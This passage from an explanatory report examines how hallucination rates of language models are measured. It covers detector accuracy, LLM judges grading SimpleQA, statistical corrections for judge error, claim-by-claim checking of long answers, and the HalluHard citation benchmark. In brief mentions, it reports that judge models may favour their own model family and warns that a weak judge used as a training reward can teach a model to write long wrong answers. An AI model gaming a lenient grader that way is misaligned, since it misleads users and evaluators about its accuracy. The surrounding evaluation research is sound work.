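The selection of articles explains some of this. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, either 60% or 40% of them are right, whatever the truth is, so the detectors used to choose the articles were bound to do badly. But AlignScore was not used in the selection and did no better than HHEM, so the summaries must be hard for other reasons too. Most of the errors were misses, and for nine of 13 detectors, unwanted hallucinations labelled consistent made up more than 70% of the mistakes.

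Tamber and colleagues later tested detectors on FaithBench and three other datasets. They left out the benign and questionable summaries. Leaving them out should make the task easier. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy in judging whole summaries.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| AlignScore-large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
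| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

HHEM and AlignScore are most accurate on the AggreFact summaries, which come from systems older than ChatGPT. Both are less accurate on all three sets written by newer models. HHEM's score on RAGTruth is particularly weak given that Vectara used RAGTruth's training examples to build HHEM.

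Tamber and colleagues got much better results with FaithJudge. Before a judge model grades a summary, FaithJudge shows it the other nine summaries of the same article with their human labels. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. The method works only for articles whose summaries people have already labeled, so it suits a fixed leaderboard better than everyday use. It also did not solve the problem of neutral statements. Of 84 summaries that people had labeled benign, FaithJudge flagged 34 and passed 50. When Tamber and colleagues added "benign" as a third label, FaithJudge applied it to only 10 of the 84.

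Detector errors feed directly into a published hallucination rate:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful summaries that the detector flags. Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its summaries. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a balanced accuracy of 85%, better than any in the table, yet it would flag 13.5% of the summaries, and most of those flags would be wrong. A detector with no false alarms but only 27% recall would flag about 1.4%. In March 2026, Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a table of results on a later version of RAGTruth, listed a Vectara detector with similar results, at 100% precision and 26.9% recall.

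The old leaderboard probably undercounted too. GPT-4o's rate of 1.5% in August 2025 amounts to about 12 of 831 summaries. FaithBench's annotators had checked GPT-4o's summaries of only 75 of the leaderboard's articles and found unwanted hallucinations in 30. Some of those articles may fall outside the 831, and one annotator's label was enough to count a summary, but neither seems likely to explain the whole gap.

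Detector errors can also distort the ranking, because models add different kinds of material. A detector that flags true background information will penalize Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one that misses subtle errors will favor the model whose errors are subtlest.

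## Language models as judges of short answers

Tests of short factual questions compare each response with a stored answer of a few words. Unlike string matching, a judge model can recognize that "two dozen episodes" agrees with "24 episodes".

### How a judge grades SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues wrote a grading prompt of almost a thousand words for SimpleQA. It gives sample responses for each of the three labels, then rules for special cases, and then the new question, stored answer and response. The judge replies with a single letter: A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted. One sample question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The prompt labels "Malia" alone as incorrect, but if the model names Malia and adds that it isn't sure about the other child, the label is "not attempted" because nothing in the response contradicts the stored answer.

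Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA's questions to be easy to grade. A human trainer wrote each one so that it had a single answer that wouldn't change over time. For example, a question could ask which city two people met in, but not just where they met. A second trainer answered the question independently, and the team kept it only if the two answers matched. The first trainer also had to find that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore harder than most of what people ask chatbots, so a model's error rate on it is a poor guide to its error rate in everyday use.

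Jackson and colleagues adapted this prompt for AA-Omniscience. They chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because its labels agreed with human grading more closely than those of GPT-5 and two openly available models.

### Rounding, hedging and several answers at once

The SimpleQA grading prompt requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the stored answer. If the stored answer is 120k, then 124k and 115k are correct, 113k is incorrect, and "around 100k" counts as not attempted. But one example in the prompt breaks this rule by accepting a height of 1.75 m for a stored answer of 1.73 m. Jackson and colleagues kept that example, and their prompt is also inconsistent in accepting "100.2 million" for a stored answer of "100 million" but grading "28.1 million" as only partially correct for a stored answer of 28.

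In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's cleaned-up version of the test, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for answers that the original grading prompt handled badly. They had a judge grade each response ten times with a high randomness setting, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Many were approximate numbers, soft refusals, or right answers with extra information. They then gave each numerical answer an acceptable range and changed the rule for responses that offer several candidate answers.

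| Stored answer | Response | Original SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha | "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" | correct | correct |
| Malia and Sasha | either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | incorrect | not attempted |
| 1.73 m | 1.75 m | correct | incorrect |
| 8,282 volunteers | 8,333 volunteers | incorrect | correct |

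If a model lists several candidates in 5 of 100 responses, its error rate could be 5 points higher under the original rules than under the new ones. AA-Omniscience's rules are closer to the new ones. One of its sample responses says the model doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The response counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the correct answer.

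Grading rules also vary for questions with several right answers. The grading prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of model uncertainty, accepts an incomplete list as long as everything on it is right, so "Malia" would be a correct answer to the question about Obama's children.

### How often judges are wrong

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the judge on two. They also had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of those answers as incorrect, but 15 of the 56 were right, so it rejected about 1.6% of the right answers.

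*Why Don't You Know?* reports 98% to 100% agreement between its judge and a human annotator. Agreement was lower in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which used a judge prompt written for wordy responses. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of 235 responses and with another on 86.0%.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten recent judge models. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and had the judges grade the stored answers. They tested each judge with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, and the 60 resulting combinations were 96.5% accurate on average. The true figure may be a little lower, because they treated a label as correct whenever at least 90% of the combinations agreed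 on it and settled only the other 47 answers by hand.

Two judges with the same accuracy can produce quite different hallucination rates. If each misgrades 3.5% of a model's answers, but one judge's mistakes are all wrong answers marked right and the other's are all right answers marked wrong, the model's two measured hallucination rates will differ by 7 percentage points.

### What judge errors do to a hallucination rate

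The formula for entailment detectors applies to judges too. If *p* is the true rate of wrong answers, *s* the judge's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, then:

observed rate = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

Suppose *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05. A model that is wrong 4% of the time will appear to be wrong 8.4% of the time, with 3.6 percentage points from real errors and 4.8 from false alarms. If a new version halves the true error rate to 2%, the observed rate falls only to 6.7%, a drop of about a fifth, because the false alarms hardly change.

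Judge errors can also make a rate too low. The observed rate equals the true rate when *p* is *f*/(1 − *s* + *f*), which is one third in this example. Below that value, false alarms outnumber missed errors, and above it the reverse is true. The same judge therefore makes a very unreliable model look better than it is and a reliable one look worse.

If *f* differs between models, the judge can rank them in the wrong order. A model with a true error rate of 2% and an *f* of 0.08 appears to be wrong 9.6% of the time, while a model with a true error rate of 4% and an *f* of 0.04 appears to be wrong 7.4% of the time. This could happen if the better model more often phrases right answers in ways that the judge marks as wrong.

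Real judges can differ by more than this. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested judges on several kinds of hallucination. A cheap judge called pplx missed 31.5% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the other items, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. If the true rate were 10%, pplx would flag 9.7% of items and GPT-6 Sol 35.3%. The pplx figure would be nearly right only because its missed hallucinations and false alarms nearly cancel out at that rate.

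### Correcting the rate with human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. It solves the formula above for *p*:

corrected rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

To estimate *s* and *f*, people grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. If they find 200 wrong answers, of which the judge flagged 180, and 200 right answers, of which it flagged 10, then *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05. Correcting for these values changes the observed rates of 8.4% and 6.7% to 4% and 2%.

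But with a sample of this size, the 95% interval around the corrected 2% runs from 0 to about 5.5%, even if the test has unlimited questions. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from *f*, so people should spend most of their time grading right answers. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the sample gives about ten right answers for each wrong one.

When errors are this rare, it can be better to do without the judge. If people graded 400 randomly chosen answers and the error rate were estimated from those grades alone, the margin of error at a true rate of 2% would be about 1.4 percentage points either way. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge has the biggest advantage over direct human grading when the true rate is near 50%, but the judge must also be accurate. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate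 enough.

Comparing two models is easier if the judge has the same *s* and *f* for both, because *f* cancels out and the true difference is the observed difference divided by *s* − *f*. In the earlier example, the observed difference of 1.7 points becomes 2. But if *s* or *f* differs between the models, using one sample for both can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026) shows this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions.

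| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Judge's labels without correction | −12.7 |
| Correction with one *s* and *f* for both models | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate *s* and *f* | −0.2 (interval from −64 to +53) |
| Human-graded sample, adjusted with the judge's labels | +14.9 |

The judge was unusually weak here. For Gemma's answers *s* − *f* was only 0.09, so the correction divided by a number close to zero. The method in the last row avoids this division. It starts with the accuracy that people find in a sample of one model's answers, then adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's scores on the full test and on that sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment is small. Only this method ranked the models correctly, though it exaggerated the gap between them.

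Judges with a stored answer are usually much more accurate than this, so reversals should be rarer in short-answer tests. Even so, Fiedler recommends publishing *s* and *f* for each model, which requires people to grade some of every compared model's answers.

### Changing the judge or the prompt

Changing the judge can change every score without changing the ranking. *SynthDocBench* (2026), a test of questions about documents, used three judges to grade the same answers.

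| Judge | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 53.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.7% | 52.2% | 36.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 70.5% | 57.3% |

Qwen3-VL leads GPT-4o by about 10 points under all three judges. However, GPT-4o's measured accuracy is 17 points higher when the judge is Claude instead of GPT-5, so scores from different judges can't show whether a model has improved. These judges rate answers on a scale, and changing the pass mark affects accuracy even more. Raising it from 4 to 8 lowers GPT-4o's accuracy under GPT-5 from 62.7% to 29.9%.

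Judges also differ in the kind of error they make. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asked 29 models for a biography of Martin Monperrus, listed the false statements, and had judges look for them in the texts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each found 87.5% of them, but 35% of GPT-5.2's flags were wrong, compared with about 1% of Gemini's. GPT-5.2 would therefore count about 35% too many errors and Gemini about 11% too few.

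The prompt has a similar effect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes in which it marks a wrong answer as correct. Leniency was 81% with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one, although accuracy hardly changed. Reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

An instruction not to reward wordy answers can also backfire. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), a judge's agreement with human grading fell from 92% to 89% with this instruction, because the judge began to treat length as a sign of correctness. With only 93 answers, this is a difference of about three, so it may be chance. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the SimpleQA prompt to reward a model during training, does warn that a less capable judge may pass long wrong answers and so teach the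 model to write them.

A judge that labels abstentions also affects the denominator of the error rate. When Agnimo and colleagues graded 2,000 Llama 2 7B responses to short questions, their main judge excluded 233 as abstentions or unverifiable. A second judge made its own exclusions, so the two error rates could cover different sets of questions.

### Do judges favor their own model family?

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes came from marking wrong answers as correct, whichever prompt it used. They suggest that it may favor its own family, since all the answers came from another Gemini model. But the experiment didn't include answers from other companies' models, so it can't show whether Gemini 3.7 Flash is lenient towards Gemini models or towards all models.

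A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers because it favors its own family or because those answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by having judges from four families compare answers from all four, then checking whether each family's answers did better with its own judge than with the other three. All four did, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Part of the reason may be familiarity, because text from its own family was easier for each judge to predict.

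Other studies differ on which judges do this. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern among leading models.

None of these three studies had judges compare short answers with a stored one. A stored answer makes the label depend less on the judge's preferences, so the bias is probably smaller in tests like SimpleQA, but it could still change the label in borderline cases. One precaution is to use a judge from a company whose models aren't in the test. Another is to use several judges. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) takes the majority label from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judges.

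### When the stored answer is wrong

A majority vote doesn't help if the stored answer is wrong, because all the judges compare responses with the same wrong answer. Wei and colleagues estimated that 3% of questions were faulty, based on the 1,000 that the third trainer answered. Of these, 28 had a problem in the question or its stored answer. For example, one question asked for the year in which John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at an exhibition, but it had appeared there in both 2014 and 2015.

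Haas and colleagues cut the test from 4,326 questions to 1,000, mostly for reasons other than wrong answers. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score, which combines the model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the questions it attempts.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Removing shared sources and near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
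| Removing questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balancing topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolving ambiguous questions and conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Adding acceptable ranges to numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Removing the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Near-duplicates were common. The original test had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

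Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%, because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. They also corrected some stored answers. The 12% is not an estimate of how much of the original test was faulty, because when they chose between similar questions in the earlier stages, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Models usually fail questions with wrong stored answers, so this preference probably kept a disproportionate number of faulty ones.

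Resolving the conflicts and adding the ranges raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points, and removing the easiest questions then lowered it by 2.8. The ranking of the 13 models changed only in two neighboring pairs, with DeepSeek R1 overtaking Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini overtaking Claude Sonnet 4. Both Claude models lost at least 4 points and GPT-4o lost 3.5, while o4-mini gained 2.9. The preference for difficult questions may explain much of these changes, since it disadvantaged GPT-4o and probably close relatives of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The swaps are therefore weak evidence that wrong stored answers had distorted the ranking.

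A stored answer can also be right but incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) rechecked some of the answers that Wang and colleagues had graded by hand. This time the annotators looked up the facts without seeing the stored answers. About 30% of the sampled answers labeled "incorrect" were factually right, and about 4% of those labeled "correct" were wrong. A judge that had only the stored answers rejected about 20% of the factually right answers and passed about 3% of the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues chose the sample partly by the old labels, so these percentages won't carry over directly to other tests.

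One way to find such gaps is to look for questions where many models give the same answer and are marked wrong. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* found missing synonyms this way. Feng and colleagues instead let the judge consult Wikipedia when a response doesn't match the stored answer. Their system writes its search queries from the question alone, so a wrong response can't influence which evidence it finds. The system reduced the share of right answers rejected from about 20% to 8%, but raised the share of wrong answers passed from about 3% to 7%.

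## Checking long answers claim by claim

A stored answer of a few words is little help in grading a biography or a legal memo, which can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 separate facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't. It therefore split each biography into claims and checked each one separately. Most tests of long answers now work this way.

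The evaluator first extracts the claims, usually with a language model, and drops any that nobody could check. The evaluator then looks for evidence on each remaining claim and labels the claim as supported or unsupported. Finally, the evaluator combines the labels into a score.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, one group of people corrected the lists, and another group checked each claim against the English Wikipedia. An answer's FActScore is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a system's score is the average over its answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the AI search engine Perplexity 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, with an error rate below 2%.

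These scores leave out biographies that a system declined to write. ChatGPT declined 14% of them, and InstructGPT almost none. Claims that have nothing to do with the person stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as false ones. Perplexity often copied irrelevant search results. Without the irrelevant claims, the published figures imply scores of about 85% for Perplexity and 65% for ChatGPT, so the gap would grow from 13 points to about 20.

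### One paragraph, three counts

SAFE, an automatic checker from 2024, came with LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and adds two steps. First, a language model rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, because SAFE searches Google and a search for "He died in 1825" would be useless. FActScore can leave the pronouns in because it compares every claim with one known Wikipedia article. The model then drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question.

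*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, skipping opinions, advice and fiction. Each claim must describe a single event or state, with the dates, places and other details needed to identify it.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is Longwood House?" like this:

"Longwood House is a French-owned museum on the island of Saint Helena. Napoleon lived there from 1815 until his death in 1825. It is like a time capsule."

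The only factual error is the year of Napoleon's death, which was 1821. The table shows claims that each method might plausibly extract.

| Sentence | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Longwood House is a museum; it is French-owned; it is on Saint Helena; Saint Helena is an island | Longwood House is a museum; Longwood House is French-owned; Longwood House is on Saint Helena | Longwood House is a French-owned museum on the island of Saint Helena |
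| Second | Napoleon lived there; he lived there from 1815; he died in 1825 | Napoleon lived at Longwood House; Napoleon lived at Longwood House from 1815 | Napoleon lived at Longwood House from 1815 until his death in 1825 |
| Third | It is like a time capsule | Longwood House is like a time capsule | none |
| Unsupported | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

In this example, SAFE's relevance check has removed the claim about Napoleon's death, so the only claim SAFE marks as unsupported is the harmless comparison. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, the check dropped 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the dropped claims were relevant.

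VeriScore gives the highest rate here because it doesn't split the true background into many small claims. SAFE can split very finely, and from one text it extracted "Longwood House is a place", "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum" and two overlapping claims about its being one of the best such museums. Adding details that are easy to get right can therefore lower a model's measured error rate.

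Song and colleagues had three annotators compare lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, but they had been told to favor lists with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce. The result doesn't show which method estimates the error rate more accurately.

Extractors seldom misrepresent an answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 that made no sense without their context. Most of the variation between claim counts therefore probably comes from differences in the extraction rules. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) prompts the model to split compound sentences and to "prefer recall over precision", so its lists will tend to be long. *NewsBench*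 (2026), a test of AI news reporting, also extracts too many claims at first, but keeps only those that are specific, self-contained, limited to one assertion and faithful to the answer.

### Unsupported claims and false claims

VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and shows a language model the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using the same kind of evidence. The evidence supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 3%, and was inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so 45% of this sample was unsupported, about 16 times the share that was contradicted.

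The researchers then tried to settle 15 of the inconclusive claims themselves. Two were too vague to check, the full text of a web page confirmed one, and an article weakly contradicted another. They could neither confirm nor refute the other 11. Many inconclusive claims in their data assert a connection that no snippet mentions, such as the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. A model that writes about historical causes will make more claims like this than one that lists dates of birth, and so may appear to hallucinate more.

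The score also depends on the evidence used to check the claims. *MedScore* (2025), which adapts the method to medical answers, reports that scores change greatly with the verification method.

Automatic checkers also accept many claims they should reject. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran several pipelines on answers whose claims people had labeled. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor to VeriScore that extracts and labels claims in one step. The EAVer pipeline, the newest, groups related claims, searches only when it is unsure about a group, and reuses what it finds.

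| Pipeline | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims labeled as supported |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% |

The search counts are averages over this set and a second one. SAFE searched the most and accepted the most unsupported claims, so more searching doesn't guarantee better checking. Even the best pipeline missed over a third of the unsupported claims.

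### The share of claims and the share of answers

Once the claims have labels, an evaluator can report the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. Model developers publish both kinds of figure, and one model can do better than another on the first but worse on the second.

If each claim is false with probability *e*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims has no false claims with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The share of answers with at least one is therefore:

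answer rate = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

Suppose model A gets 1.5% of its claims wrong and makes 40 claims per answer, while model B gets 2% wrong and makes 20.

| | Claims that are false | False claims per answer, on average | Answers with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 40 claims | 1.5% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Model B, 20 claims | 2% | 0.4 | 33% |

Model A is more reliable per claim, but its answers are more likely to contain an error. A is the better choice for someone who will use one fact from each answer, while B is better for someone who will forward the whole answer unchecked, unless A's 20 extra claims are worth the risk.

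The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less accurate, and they suggest this is partly because early mistakes lead to more mistakes. If model A's errors always came in threes, its average of 0.6 errors per answer would affect only 20% of answers, and it would beat B on both measures. The formula shows how length matters, but finding the share of answers that contain an error requires counting those answers.

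The rate of false claims can be calculated in two ways. Suppose one answer has 4 false claims out of 40 and another has 2 out of 5. Pooling the claims gives 6 out of 45, or 13%. Averaging the two answers' rates of 10% and 40%, as FActScore does, gives 25%. The average is higher because the short answer counts as much as the long one.

### F1@K and short answers

A model can get a perfect FActScore by stating one safe fact and stopping. LongFact's score, F1@K, is meant to prevent this by rewarding coverage as well as accuracy. K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. If an answer has *S* supported claims out of *C*, then:

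precision = *S* / *C*

recall = *S* / K, or 1 if *S* is larger than K

F1@K then combines the two with the same formula as token F1.

With K set to 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so it scores 0.40. An answer with 30 claims, ten of them unsupported, has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.80, twice as much. Once an answer has K supported claims, adding more doesn't raise recall, though it still raises precision a little.

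This happened to GPT-4o when Song and colleagues tested 16 models on FreshQA, whose questions mostly need only short answers, with K set to 4. GPT-4o made 3.4 claims per answer on average, and the evidence supported 74.7% of them. Claude 3 Haiku made 5.5, with 72.7% supported, and got the higher score. An answer with GPT-4o's averages would score about 0.69, and one with Haiku's would score about 0.84. Song and colleagues attribute part of the difference to GPT-4o's shorter, more direct answers.

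The choice of K can matter more than the choice of model. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of any model tested on it, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64.

Song and colleagues instead set K for each subject to the median number of claims in all the models' answers. Adding a few models that make many claims can therefore raise K and lower the scores of models whose answers haven't changed. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, sets K to the median number of supported claims, so its K will usually be lower.

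F1@K also gives an answer with no supported claims a score of 0, whether the model declined to answer or made up everything. It is a reasonable measure of how informative and accurate an answer is overall, but a higher score doesn't mean a model hallucinates less.

### Harder questions with required citations

By 2025, models from the GPT-5 family had brought the hallucination rate on LongFact down to about 1% without web access, partly because its topics are well documented online. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) designed *HalluHard* to stay difficult even for models that can search the web. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model playing the user then asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model is instructed to give a citation for each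 factual claim.

For the three subjects other than coding, the judge extracts claims that cite a source and attribute some content to it. It searches for the source in up to five rounds, opening up to about two web pages and one PDF in each. It then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words in total, and a small version of GPT-5 checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. SAFE, by contrast, uses only Google's snippets, so it can miss support deep in a paper.

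To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per subject and checked five random claims from each answer. They argue that a fixed sample stops models from gaining by making fewer claims. But it also hides the effect of length, because an answer with 30 claims can get the same error rate as one with ten while containing three times as many errors. The count also excludes claims without a citation.

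Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge reads the whole response and marks it as hallucinated if it contains even one nonexistent package, import or function. The table shows hallucination rates for two models from late 2025.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
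| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search helped a great deal with research and medicine. It made little difference to GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and made Opus slightly worse at coding.

The bottom row is hard to interpret because it averages three claim rates with one answer rate. With web search, Opus had a rate of about 29% in both medicine and coding, but the rate is per claim in medicine and per response in coding. In coding, 71% of its responses were free of the errors that the judge looked for. In research, the extractor found about 13 claims per answer in a sample of ten. If errors were independent, a claim rate of 29.6% would mean that about 99% of such answers contained at least one hallucination.

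However, errors in these conversations aren't independent. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer to a research question appeared again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates also rose from turn to turn in the three subjects with citations, but fell in coding, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

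One model in Fan and colleagues' tests cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The statement is wrong, because SimpleQA's questions were chosen to have answers that would not change. A program that only looked up the reference would have missed the error, because the paper exists and the citation was correct.

Citing a real source that doesn't support the claim is a separate failure from inventing a source, and it is harder to catch because somebody has to read the source. It is a failure of faithfulness, but the claim may still be true, so HalluHard's rates don't measure the share of statements that are false.

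Web search also affects the two failures differently. The last column of the table below gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. It is the total hallucination rate on research questions minus the rate of bad references.

| Model, research questions | Reference missing or wrong | Reference real, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
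| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, search removed most of the bad references but hardly changed the share of real references with unsupported claims. Some claims that used to cite invented papers may now misdescribe real ones. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. They also note that GPT cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Claude's advantage may therefore come partly from citing pages it could read.

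### How far to trust HalluHard's judge

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours extracting and checking the claims in ten research answers. The extractor found every claim that the students had found and wrongly included one other. Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges with the students' agreed labels on the roughly 120 claims that everyone had extracted.

| Comparison | Does the reference exist? | Does it support the claim? |
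|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge did best on support, but it led the OpenAI model by only about four claims. In about half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little of the source text. In a second check, a person reviewed 100 of the HalluHard judge's decisions on legal claims and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on support.

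Many disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one reference because the model gave the article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. It rejected another claim because a book on learning supported the general advice but not the sample questions the model had added. The judge's instructions count partial support as no support, so some of HalluHard's hallucinations are small slips or overstatements. The judge was also sometimes too lenient, and Fan and colleagues don't publish separate rates for the two kinds of mistake. Without those rates, nobody can correct the hallucination rates for the judge's errors, and a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

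## Human fact-checking

HalluHard tested its judge against labels from two students. Researchers test most automatic measures against human labels, and studies comparing ROUGE with judge models do the same. But people miss errors and disagree about what counts as a hallucination, so their labels need checking too.

### How people make the labels

Checkers can confirm only what their sources contain. Min and colleagues' checkers used only Wikipedia, so they would have marked a true detail found only in a newspaper interview as unsupported. Kamalloo and colleagues' graders could search the web. Time also limits what checkers can confirm. Fan and colleagues' students needed about an hour per answer. Someone with five minutes could confirm that a cited paper exists, but probably not that it supports the claim.

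Some cases depend on the written definition and not on the evidence, as when a summary adds a true detail that the article lacks.

When several people label the same item, researchers can combine the labels through discussion, another person's decision or a vote. TRUE, a collection that puts several sets of labeled summaries into one format, combines labels differently for two of them. In SummEval, three experts rated the consistency of 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5, and TRUE counts a summary as hallucinated if any expert gave it less than 5. In QAGS-C, three annotators labeled each sentence of 235 summaries, and TRUE takes the majority label for each sentence.

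The number of graders who must flag a summary before it counts as hallucinated can matter more than the graders' skill. Suppose 10% of summaries contain a hallucination, and each of three graders independently catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The measured rate is about 23% if one flag is enough and about 8% if at least two are required.

### What kappa shows

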